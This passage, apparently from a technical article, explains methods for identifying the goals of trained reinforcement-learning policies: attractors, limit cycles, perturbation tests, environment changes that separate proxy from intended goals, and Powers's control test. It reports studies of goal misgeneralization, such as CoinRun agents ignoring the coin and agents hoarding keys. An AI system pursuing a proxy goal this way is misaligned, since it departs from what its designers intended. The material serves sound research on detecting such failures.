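For example, suppose an agent in the six-cell corridor sees a red or a green light before it sets off, and has learned to go to the left end after red and to the right end after green. From cell 3 it may finish in cell 1 or cell 6. A map that records only positions would need two arrows out of cell 3, and the agent would seem to choose at random. The remedy is to define the state as the pair (s, m), where s is the state of the environment and m the hidden state. If o(s) is what the agent observes in s, and U is the network's rule for updating its memory,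 then the next pair is

s′ = T(s, π(o(s), m)) and m′ = U(o(s), m).

Each pair of environment state and memory state again has exactly one successor if both the policy and the environment are deterministic. An investigator can now perturb the agent's position and its memory separately. If she always starts with a blank memory, she examines only some of the possible states, much as with the lander.

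Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied joint systems of this kind. In one task, an agent had to find its way through a 10-by-10 maze while seeing only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it. When the agent reached the goal, the environment returned it to the start of the same maze, but the network kept its hidden state. Li and colleagues also trained agents on procedurally generated video games, and used three types of recurrent network and two training methods. After a few attempts at the same maze or level, the agents settled into repeating one route, and their hidden states traced a closed loop. The paper identifies these loops as limit cycles, which are isolated cycles that nearby runs approach.

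They tested this by disturbing either the agent's position or its hidden state, and in most cases the system soon returned to its loop. They also followed pairs of runs that differed very slightly at the start. The gap between the runs tended to shrink over 1,000 steps in trained networks and grow in networks with random parameters. Recovery took much longer in the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where moving enemies or fish determine much of what the agent sees.

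The resets complicate this finding. An agent that always returns to the same start receives a repeating stream of observations, which alone might make its hidden state cycle. Li and colleagues therefore recorded one round of observations and replayed it repeatedly to a trained network, starting from 100,000 random hidden states. The network settled into many stable loops, but in most of them its actions would not have produced the recorded observations. These "ghost orbits" could not persist if the network were controlling the agent. Only a few tight clusters of loops had actions consistent with the recording. Replaying recordings to a policy may thus produce attractors that the closed-loop system doesn't have.

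In a further test, agents received the part of a settled hidden state that correlated most strongly with behaviour, and the rest was randomised. These agents took the best route almost at once, and the typical time to settle fell from about 250 steps to about 50. This is direct evidence that position alone does not determine what such an agent will do.

This kind of limit cycle still doesn't identify the policy's target. The agent travels from the start to the goal, and then the environment resets it to the start. Because the reset ends each journey at the goal, as an absorbing cell would, an investigator would have to switch off the reset to see whether the agent would have gone further.

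Walking robots produce cycles without any resets. Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, studied a simulated four-legged robot whose recurrent network had learned to walk at a commanded velocity. While the robot walked forward at 2 metres per second, they pushed it by suddenly changing its body's velocity. The network's recurrent state left its usual loop and returned within one to two gait cycles. They take this to confirm a stable limit cycle, but the evidence comes from one robot, and its training had already included random changes in velocity. When they varied the commanded speed from 0.8 to 2 metres per second, the loop stayed roughly elliptical but grew with speed.

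The robot's position has no attractor because the robot keeps walking, so the cycle appears only if the investigator leaves position out of the state. The goal is more naturally described as matching the commanded velocity than as the cycle, since the reward was for matching that velocity and the gait is how the robot does it. Plotting velocity against the command would show the target more clearly than plotting leg positions.

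### Attractors inside the network

Some researchers look for attractors in the hidden state itself. In *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024) trained recurrent networks to balance a pendulum, with some networks observing only its angle. In these networks, the hidden dynamics developed a stable fixed point, a state that the network returns to. As training went on, this point moved towards the state for an upright pendulum. Across five training runs, the agent earned more reward the closer the point was to its final position. An uncontrolled pendulum is unstable when upright, so the fixed point reflects what the network learned and not merely the physics. It is untested whether the fixed point could be interpreted this way without knowing the task beforehand.

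However, a network's hidden state does not always come to rest. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025), Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues compared recurrent networks trained on the same decision task by reinforcement learning and by supervised learning, in which the network sees the correct answers. The supervised networks settled almost exclusively into fixed points. The networks trained by reinforcement learning also held their final choices in fixed points, but they often represented the incoming evidence with quasi-periodic activity, which oscillates without ever repeating exactly. A search for exact repeats would miss such an attractor, so the investigator should check whether activity stays within a bounded region.

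How long a disturbance lasts also matters. In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, researchers disturbed a trained network that had just planned a route only slightly better than an alternative. The plan survived a weak disturbance. A stronger one, aimed at a single location on the alternative route, made the network represent that entire route, but it returned to its original plan when the disturbance ended. A hand-built network kept representing the alternative. The two networks looked alike during the disturbance, and only their activity afterwards showed that the trained one had a single stable plan.

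In *Goals as dynamical attractors*, Aenugu uses the idea to explain commitment, people's tendency to stay with one goal when they could switch to another. The study combines simulations with behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to imitate human players' choices. Aenugu tested measures of attraction on artificial dynamical systems with known properties, then used them to look for attractor modes in recurrent networks trained with reinforcement learning. Pursuing a goal produced modes that stabilised the choice of that goal, and progress towards the goal changed the modes' properties.

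The study belongs to a larger project on persistence and is a chapter of Aenugu's doctoral thesis, *Building agency* (2027). The thesis describes a game in which players collect tokens of three types and earn points only for a complete set of seven. The chances of getting each type shift every 30 rounds, and players often stayed with a set they had nearly finished when another had better prospects. *Building momentum* explains this by goal momentum, the progress made so far multiplied by the current rate of progress. The preprint on attractors also concludes that the cost of switching goals comes from resistance to the dynamics of the current goal, but the thesis's abstract presents this as a hypothesis.

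An attractor here is a commitment that ends when the set is complete, whereas the end states of a maze are places where the agent stays. If a trained policy works this way, the state has to include the agent's progress toward completing the set. Moving the agent across the board might not change its goal, but removing five of its six tokens might.

### When the policy or the world is random

Nasir and Zenati leave random systems to future work, but many policies choose their actions partly at random, and real environments have many small disturbances. A random system may never settle permanently, so it needs a looser definition of an attractor.

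In the corridor of six cells, without randomness, cell 3 attracts the runs that start in cells 1 to 4, and the pair {5, 6} attracts the rest. If the agent instead follows its table 90% of the time and otherwise steps left or right at random, every cell can lead to every other, and neither attractor is permanent. The agent takes about 40 steps on average to get from cell 5 to cell 4, and about 440 to get from cell 3 to cell 5. In the long run, wherever it began, it spends 82% of its time in cell 3 and less than 9% in cells 5 and 6 together, although a third of the starts led to that pair without randomness.

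These shares make up the long-run distribution μ, which replaces the list of end states. One more step leaves μ unchanged, so μ(j) = Σᵢ μ(i)P(i, j) for every state j, where P(i, j) is the probability of going from state i to state j. Metastable regions, which the system enters easily and rarely leaves, replace basins. The noisy corridor would seem to have two resting places in a run of 10 steps, but a run of 10,000 steps would mostly show the one at cell 3.

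Even the long-run distribution can be misleading if some event eventually ends every run. Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, studied a simulated two-legged walker that receives random pushes and stays down once it falls. If it can fall from any state, the only attractor in the strict sense is the fallen state, which is not what the policy steers towards.

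Talele and Byl recorded the walker's state each time its left foot landed, leaving out how far it had travelled. They treated states closer than a set distance as the same, simulated every possible push from each one, and so obtained a table of transition probabilities. From this table they computed two quantities. The metastable distribution gives the probability of each state on the condition that the walker hasn't fallen yet. The mean first passage time is the average number of steps before a fall. From state i it is

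t(i) = 1 + Σ P(i, j) t(j), summed over all states j except the fallen one.

If the walker forgets its starting state long before it is likely to fall, a single mean time to falling, 1/(1 − λ₂) steps, describes the whole system. Here λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table and equals the chance of surviving the next step.

The first policy was trained without pushes. Left undisturbed for 250 gait cycles, it neither fell nor settled into a regular cycle, and its states varied chaotically within a bounded region. With a 60% chance of a push in each gait cycle, it lasted about 32 steps on average. A second policy, trained with pushes, lasted about 10,467 under the same conditions. In the model, the second policy never fell when certain 600-newton pushes were all forwards or all backwards, but it fell after 32,260 steps on average when the two were mixed. An investigator who tested one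 direction at a time would have wrongly concluded that it always recovers.

These times also matter for choosing K. A run should be long enough that the starting state no longer affects where the system is, but short compared with the time the system takes to leave the region. If the first time is not much shorter than the second, the region hardly counts as an end state. The time to leave also depends on the disturbances. With a 2% chance of a push per gait cycle, Talele and Byl's second policy stayed up for about 958,000 cycles on average when no push came in the first tenth of a second of a cycle, and for about 4,900 when pushes could come then too.

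## Changing the environment to tell rival goals apart

Even an accurate map of end states doesn't show which feature of an end state the policy heads for. Several features are usually found in the same place, such as an object, a nearby wall, a direction and a set of coordinates, so an investigator has to separate them to find out which one matters.

### Four goals, one end state

If an agent learned in a corridor of cells numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, with a coin and a brick wall both in cell 7, at least four policies would have earned full reward. The agent may head for the coin, head for the wall, head for cell 7 whatever it contains, or move right whatever it sees. Under each policy, cell 7 is the only attractor and its basin is the whole corridor, so state perturbations cannot tell the four policies apart.

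The investigator therefore changes the corridor. She extends it to cell 10, puts the coin in cell 3, and puts a wall that the agent can walk through in cell 5. The new end of the corridor has no bricks, only an edge that the agent can't cross. The four policies now end in four different cells:

| Corridor | Heads for the coin | Moves right | Heads for the wall | Heads for cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
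| As in training | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Coin moved to cell 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Passable wall moved to cell 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Extended to cell 10, with the coin and a passable wall in cell 7 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| All three changes | 3 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

Each change separates one policy from the other three, so an investigator who makes one change at a time needs three tests. Making all three changes at once takes only one test, but the corridor then looks less like the one in training. If the agent moves back and forth or gets stuck, the investigator learns nothing about its goal and can't tell which change caused the failure. It makes sense to try the combined change first and test the changes separately if the agent fails in this way.

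The starting cell matters too. If touching the coin ends the episode, cell 3 is absorbing, so an agent that starts in cell 1 stops there whichever policy it has. An agent that starts in cell 4 touches the coin only if it has the policy that heads for the coin.

A fifth policy, which heads for the far end of the corridor, would match "moves right" in every row. To tell the two apart, the investigator could bend the corridor so that its last few cells run back to the left. A policy that always moves right would stop at the bend.

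### Designing the changes

To tell rival goals apart, the investigator lists the features that coincided in training, builds environments that separate them, and keeps the description that correctly predicts the end state in every one. The candidate descriptions g₁, …, gₖ pick out the same states in every training environment, so she looks for an environment e in which the sets g₁(e), …, gₖ(e) do not overlap. She should write down the predictions before she runs the policy, since it is easy to find some description that fits an end state afterwards.

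*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines which environment layouts, called levels, separate a true goal from a proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal.

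The words "at least one" make this definition too weak for identifying a goal. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the corner of a maze, and the cheese lies on one of them. A mouse heading for the corner will reach the cheese only if it takes that route. The level is distinguishing by the definition, but a mouse that reaches the cheese could have either goal. An investigator needs levels in which the two goals lead to different end states whichever route the policy takes.

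### Coins, walls and the end of a level

Langosco and colleagues ran the founding experiments of this kind on modified versions of Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and learned to play competently. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

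An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it by accident, so a test like this needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also saw it jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was in view behind it.

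Comparisons with that baseline reflect skill as well as goals, because the simple program dies more easily than the trained agent. Langosco and colleagues used a more useful baseline, an estimate of how often a policy that ignored the coin would hit it. Their agent hit the coin more often than this estimate, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

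Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents were much less likely to skip the coin and run to the end, and raising that share reduced the error further. This supports the view that the original agent skipped the coin because the coin had always been at the end of the level during training, not because it couldn't see coins.

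"The end of the level" could still mean either of two candidate goals from the corridor, moving right or heading for the wall. To separate them, the experimenters made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which is evidence that its goal was moving right rather than reaching the wall. But the agent always started on the left, so its goal could also have been to move away from its starting point. Starting it at the right-hand end would test that.

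The passable wall also showed that a network's value estimates can mislead investigators about its goal. The training algorithm adjusts two components together, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to states just before the wall, yet the actor kept moving right. Across 950 images, the critic's average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. An investigator who inferred the goal from the critic would have concluded that it was the wall. Dash's grid agents could not show this kind of mismatch, because they chose each move by comparing values.

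### When training separates the features only rarely

Langosco and colleagues varied their maze experiment by placing the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner during training, with region sizes from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though running to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

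Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this. Rewards are scaled so that the return in any level lies between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels that are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If training only gets within ε of the best possible average return, and α is no larger than ε, training may settle on this policy. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

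In the maze experiments, mice trained on a fixed mixture of mazes kept pursuing the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in at least about 10% of them. When the proxy was a dish on which the cheese usually lay, about 1% was enough. Together with the 2% figure for CoinRun, these results suggest that the threshold depends heavily on the task. An investigator therefore has to list as possible goals the features that nearly always coincided with the reward in training, as well as those that always did.

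Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested policies on 122 versions of a single maze, with the same walls and starting square but the cheese in a different place each time. They coloured each square by the return the policy earned when the cheese was there. Policies trained with more distinguishing levels, or by more advanced methods, succeeded for a larger share of the squares. This design is a good model for attractor analysis because only one feature varies, so differences between the tests can't come from the layout of the walls. The plot also shows which cheese positions a description of the policy holds for, which an average over random mazes would hide.

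### Colour, shape and what the network receives

Separating an object from its location does not show which of the object's properties a policy responds to. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. When the agent could reach the gem without passing through the line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). The obvious conclusion is that it had learned to look for yellow things, not lines.

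Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found problems with this test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. This made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time, so in some trials the gem may have been the only object the agent could see. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow.

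They built a simpler 5 × 5 maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours and no dead ends, and trained over 1,000 agents. The first 100 differed only in random seed. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several showed no preference. When the line was green, many preferred it to the gem.

The switch from colour to shape is partly explained by how the network receives an image, which is as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either grid or both, and nothing in training favours one of these options. An agent that relies on the green grid will readily go to a green line but can barely detect a red one. In mazes with black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between red and green lines. An agent's preference between those two lines accounted for 56%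 of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56), so something besides the choice of grid also mattered.

The list of candidate features should therefore describe what the network receives, not just what a person sees on the screen. The results also show that a conclusion about one network may not hold for another trained the same way. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

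Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured agents' skill as well as their preferences. In their mazes, a trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object and a random agent about 96, so long episodes indicate that an agent has lost its skill and that its choices are weak evidence of what it prefers. Some agents lost their skill when the line was blue. An agent on its way to one object also steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so a score of 80% in these mazes counts as a full preference.

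Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, extended such choice tests to many objects. They trained agents to find one object, such as a red cross, or first one object and then another. They then tested each agent on every pair of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never met. This gave 276 kinds of test environment, with 100 episodes in each. To check whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score and assumed that an agent prefers A to B with probability

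P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A))).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since agents trained without a distractor object had never had to choose between two objects. For agents like these, a ranking of objects describes the effective goal better than any single target.

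Shape usually influenced the networks' choices more than colour did, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. Brown and Young used different objects and larger images, so neither result is a general rule about what networks learn.

They also found that features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second. A simplified version of their model shows how this can happen. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises the goal's value to 2 by changing both equally. If all values start at zero, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. A black cross then already has a value of 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 each to "black" and "cross". The final values are 1.5 for "cross", 1 for "red" and 0.5 for "black". The agent would therefore prefer a red ring to a black ring, although its latest goal was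 black.

The full model gives features different weights and lets training on one feature affect others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. They trained each agent with a single seed and used one type of network, so it is unclear how widely the model applies. Test designers should include features of earlier training goals in the list, even if the latest training never rewarded them.

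### Finding features that nobody listed

The design rule depends on the investigator thinking of the right features. Some methods developed to remedy goal misgeneralization could help identify them.

One method uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy actually earns. A mouse that heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained policies on levels that an automated adversary had selected for high regret. The adversary found levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal without being told what the proxy was. In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, all the regret-based methods they tried produced policies that pursued the intended goal when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. An investigator could run the same search on a finished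 policy and look for what the high-regret levels have in common.

The search can find only levels that its generator can produce. It also depends on a good estimate of the best possible return. In a more complex game, the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary random sampling when it had to estimate that return from the policy's own best attempts. High regret may mean only that a level is too hard for the policy, so the investigator still has to check where the runs end.

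Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm that proposes rival goals directly. It compared rewarded and unrewarded images from training with images from 50 CoinRun levels where coins were placed randomly and for which it received no reward information. It then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person chose between two pictures, one typical of each candidate. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two rewards without a human choice. The algorithm is proprietary, and the experiment covers only one game, in which the confusion between these two goals was already well known.

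A language model may be able to suggest candidates too. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo runs of a mouse trained with cheese near the upper right corner and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. This is encouraging, but the confusion is simple and may have appeared in the model's training data.

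The model then compared pairs of runs in mazes with the cheese in random places, and its preferences were used to build a new reward for further training in the original mazes. This improved results for seven of the ten region sizes. It did not help when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place; in that case, the cheese and the corner remained indistinguishable throughout.

### Goals that are quantities

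Some policies steer towards a particular value of a quantity, such as a distance, rather than towards a place. Suppose an agent stays about three cells behind a ball that drifts back and forth at random along a line. The agent's finishing positions would be as spread out as the ball's, but its distance from the ball would stay about the same.

William Powers, who used control theory to explain behaviour, devised a test for such cases, described in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978). The investigator picks a quantity that the system might be controlling, disturbs it, and compares its observed variance with the variance expected if nothing opposed the disturbance. If the agent stood still, the ball's drift might give the distance a variance of 100, meaning that it typically strayed about 10 cells from its average. If the observed variance is only 4, the distance typically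 strays about 2 cells, so the agent's movements are cancelling most of the disturbance. If the observed variance is close to 100, the agent is probably not controlling the distance. *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, a paper on evaluating psychological therapies, explains that the investigator then drops that hypothesis and tries another.

The test works without knowing the target value. Mindreadings' *Nature of Control*, an online tracking exercise, gives the example of a person who deliberately keeps a cursor about an inch to the right of a target line. The cursor's average error, measured from the line, is large, but so is the ratio of expected to observed variation, which shows that the person controls the cursor well. For the agent and the ball, the ratio is 25, and the average distance of three cells then gives the target value.

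The expected variance must include the agent's own movement, because an agent that moves for unrelated reasons also changes the distance. In the example, the agent's position has a variance of about 104 if the distance is unrelated to where the ball is. If the agent moved just as much but ignored the ball, the distance would have a variance of 100 + 104 = 204. Powers uses a sum of this kind as the expected value. If the expected value were 100, the ball's variance alone, an agent that moved independently of the ball would seem to be making the disturbance worse. In a simulator, an investigator can estimate the expected variance by replaying the agent's actions from another run while the ball follows a new path. This also accounts for any stability that comes from the environment itself.

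Powers tried the test on people. Each person watched four cursors on a screen and moved a single handle, which pushed two of the cursors one way and the other two the opposite way. A separate random disturbance also moved each cursor. Each person chose one cursor to hold steady, and the test could identify which one. In short runs, chance sometimes made the other cursors seem slightly controlled or slightly destabilised, but this effect nearly disappeared in ten-minute runs.

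He then asked them to keep some other aspect of the display constant, such as the difference in height between two cursors that the handle moved in opposite directions. Both cursors then wandered up and down together. If each disturbance has a variance of 100 and control is perfect, the handle's effect on each cursor has a variance of 50. The difference between the cursors has an expected variance of 400 and an observed variance of 0. But each cursor on its own has an expected variance of 150 and an observed variance of 50, so it would seem partly controlled. A quantity can pass a lenient version of the test just because it is related to the controlled one. The investigator should compare several candidates and prefer the one that the system stabilises most strongly.

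Mindreadings' *Just Following Instructions* describes a similar case, in which a person adjusts the size of a disk shown with other disks. As long as the surrounding disks stay the same, the person seems to be controlling the disk's size. Changing the surrounding disks shows that the person is controlling its size relative to them, which could not have been learned by disturbing the disk alone.

Powers also checks whether the system senses the quantity. When he covered the controlled cursor with cardboard, the person could no longer control it, but covering the other cursors made no difference. The equivalent for a trained network is to remove an object from the observation but leave it in the environment. Filling the gap with ordinary background is better than leaving a blank patch, which might itself confuse the network.

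A search for the observation that correlates best with the agent's actions can miss the quantity the agent controls. In Powers's experiments, people moved a handle to control a quantity against a disturbance they couldn't see directly. The correlation between the handle's movements and the controlled quantity was usually below 0.1, because good control leaves little variation in that quantity. The correlation between the handle's movements and the disturbance was usually above 0.99 in magnitude.

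Langosco and colleagues' last game, Keys and Chests, shows a limit of the test. The agent collects keys in a maze and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

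The natural description of its goal is "as many keys as possible", so there is no fixed number for it to return to. Suppose an investigator secretly gave the agent two extra keys. An agent that wanted a fixed number would collect two fewer, but this one would presumably collect the rest as before. Because it would not oppose the disturbance, she would wrongly conclude from Powers's test that it doesn't care about keys. If she took two keys away and put them back in the maze, it would probably fetch them. To detect this kind of goal, she has to disturb the quantity in both directions and check whether the agent reverses losses but leaves gains alone.

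## Deciding whether a stable end state is a goal

A policy can settle in a state that it isn't steering towards, so an investigator who infers goals from end states alone will report some goals that the policy doesn't have. The investigator will also miss goals that the policy pursues without ever settling.

### End states that are not goals

Sometimes the world takes the agent to its end state. Suppose the floor of a ten-cell corridor is a conveyor belt that moves the agent one cell to the right every second step. The trained policy finishes in cell 10 from every start, but so does an agent that does nothing. The investigator should therefore repeat her runs with an inactive policy, if the environment allows one, and with a policy that moves at random. If p is the share of the trained policy's runs that finish in an end state, and p₀ is the share of the baseline's runs that finish there,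 then

log₂(p / p₀)

counts how many times the policy has doubled the chance of that outcome. For cell 10 and the inactive baseline, p and p₀ are both 1, so the count is zero. If the policy instead held its place in cell 4 from every start, and one random run in 64 finished there, the count would be 6.

A count of zero doesn't prove that the policy has no goal. An agent whose goal is cell 10 may simply let the belt carry it there. Speed may reveal the goal, because an agent that also walks to the right arrives in about a third of the time the belt alone takes. Reversing the belt is a better test. The inactive agent then ends in cell 1, while an agent that heads for cell 10 walks against the belt and still gets there.

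Baselines are less help when an agent is stuck. Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained to find a yellow line, occasionally got stuck in a corner of the maze. A random policy would soon have wandered out, so the corner would get a high count even though the agent probably wasn't pursuing it. One check is to remove the walls that form the corner. An agent that was only pushing against them will carry on through the gap. Another check is to build a similar corner away from the agent's usual routes. If the agent goes out of its way to reach the new corner, corners of that kind may be its target. If it gets stuck only in corners it happens to pass, they are more likely traps.

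Blocking the usual route tests whether the agent can reach the same end by other means, one of Nagel's two marks of a goal-directed system. The investigator closes the mouse's usual passage, leaves a longer one open and sees where the mouse finishes. If it still reaches the same place, that is strong evidence that the place is a goal, since a memorised series of turns would have led the mouse into the new wall. If it fails, she learns much less, because the corner may be the mouse's goal even if it lacks the skill to find another way there, especially if no passage in its training mazes was ever blocked.

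*Discovering agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent using a similar idea. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. An online summary of the work, also called *Discovering Agents*, gives the example of a rock that happens to be the best size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe. The rock doesn't count as an agent because it would not grow to fit a wider pipe.

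This test needs care with a trained network, because its parameters no longer change. If the investigator secretly swapped the left and right controls, a mouse without memory would run the wrong way, however strongly its training had directed it to the cheese. She can make the change visible to the policy, provided its training included changes of that kind. She can instead retrain copies under the new rules, but this tests the training process as well as the finished policy.

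### Goals that are not end states

If a corridor's two ends are joined to make a ring, a policy that always moves right never settles. The agent circles forever, so its attractor contains every cell and doesn't identify a target. Its behaviour is still perfectly regular, because its position changes in the same way at each step. The investigator should therefore record changes in position as well as positions, and compare those changes with the ones a random policy produces.

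The agent in Keys and Chests, which kept collecting keys it didn't need, can be misread in the opposite way. If the maze holds eight keys, its runs might all end with eight collected, and eight would look like a target. To find out whether the agent was aiming for eight or just ran out of keys, the investigator can add more and see whether it resumes collecting. The same check works for an agent that stops at a wall or runs out of fuel.

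A time limit can also hide a goal by ending the episode before the policy reaches it. Suppose a robot is loading ten boxes onto a truck and the time limit stops it after six. The episode ends with six boxes on the truck and the robot somewhere between the truck and the pile. Starting the robot with seven boxes already loaded may be a safer test than extending the time limit, because a longer run may put the policy in conditions it never met in training, particularly if it observes a clock or has a memory. If the robot starts with seven boxes loaded, adds the other three and stops, its goal was probably a full truck. If it starts carrying boxes back to the pile, "load the boxes" was the wrong description of its goal.

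### Does every attractor count as optimization?

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves from a broad basin to a small target set despite perturbations. Critics object that this is little more than a system with an attractor. They say the clause about perturbations adds nothing, because a push that leaves the system inside the basin cannot change where it ends up. Under this definition, a metal bar heated at one end counts as optimizing for an even temperature, and a galaxy with a large black hole at its centre may count as optimizing for a larger black hole.

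Flint acknowledges that attractors and optimizers are close concepts, and treats optimization as a matter of degree. The wiki page *Defining optimization* accepts that attractors represent optimizers, but adds that agents are the more interesting class. One critic argues that learning separates agents from attractors, because an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. By contrast, a ball reaches the lowest point only where the ground slopes down to it. If this is right, an attractor found in one maze is weak evidence of agency, and researchers need evidence from many mazes.

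Whether the target set must be small is also in dispute. Flint uses the requirement to exclude the capped bottle of water, and to classify the universe's drift towards disorder as extremely weak optimization at most, since nearly all of its possible configurations are disordered already. Critics raise several difficulties:

- The analyst chooses the basin. With a cap that lets water in but not out, a bottle in a damp room would slowly gather the water. Whether it counts as an optimizing system depends on whether the basin includes water outside the bottle.
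- Anyone can enlarge a basin artificially by adding irrelevant variables that return to zero at every step. The target stays the same size, so the system seems to optimize more strongly.
- If size means probability, a successful optimizer makes its target large, because the system is very likely to end up there.
- A system might keep a chess set in one position but lose interest once someone disturbs it. Its basin is no larger than its target, yet keeping the position seems a perfectly good goal.

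Some critics would replace the target set with a utility function, which scores how good each state is. This allows for goals without an end point, such as travelling as fast as possible. But a function that scores every state equally would fit any behaviour, so this version needs a measure of how sharply the function separates good states from bad ones.

An investigator studying a trained policy can avoid much of this dispute by replacing it with a baseline policy and leaving the environment unchanged. The size of a target is then p₀, the share of baseline runs that end in it. Irrelevant variables return to zero under either policy, so the comparison excludes them. The successful optimizer is no longer a paradox, because its target is likely under the trained policy and unlikely under the baseline. The chess position also qualifies if it would drift under an inactive policy. The answer still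 depends on the baseline. An investigator who compares a robot with random motor commands will find targets almost everywhere, including in its ability to stand up.

### Agents and devices

One can ask which kind of explanation better predicts a policy's behaviour, instead of comparing the policy with other policies. One kind is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The other kind describes its mechanism. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this choice into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*.

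Some of the following examples come from Dennett. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. For a thermostat, "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal of what it does. So a system that merely reacts can still be easiest to understand as an agent.

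In their experiments, something moves through a small grid world with four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its context, meaning the kind of cell ahead and its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, there are 24 contexts. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the best route, with occasional errors. If both descriptions are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

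P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device)).

A reader can apply their formulas by hand to a ten-move path down a straight corridor to a balloon, where each step has exactly one best move.

1. The agent description predicts a best move with probability (m + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of moves so far and m is how many of them were best. Over ten best moves this gives 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11. There were four balloons to choose from, so the path has a probability of at least 1/44.
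2. The device description predicts a move with probability (m + 1)/(n + 4), where n is the number of earlier visits to the same context and m is how often the same move followed. Nine moves with an empty cell ahead give 1/4 × 2/5 × … × 9/12 = 1/220. The tenth has the balloon ahead, which is a new context with a probability of 1/4, so the path has a probability of 1/880.
3. The odds are 20 to 1 for an agent, a probability of about 0.95.

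If the path instead turns into a side passage after five moves, although the corridor ahead is clear, the agent description gives it the same probability as before, because turning was the best move. By then the device description predicts going straight when the way is clear, so it gives the turn a probability of only 1/9. Its probability for the whole path falls to 1/40,320, and the probability of an agent rises to 0.999. A turn like this is strong evidence of an agent because the destination explains it and the immediate surroundings don't.

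Orseau and colleagues scored several kinds of path. Each score below is the negative logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
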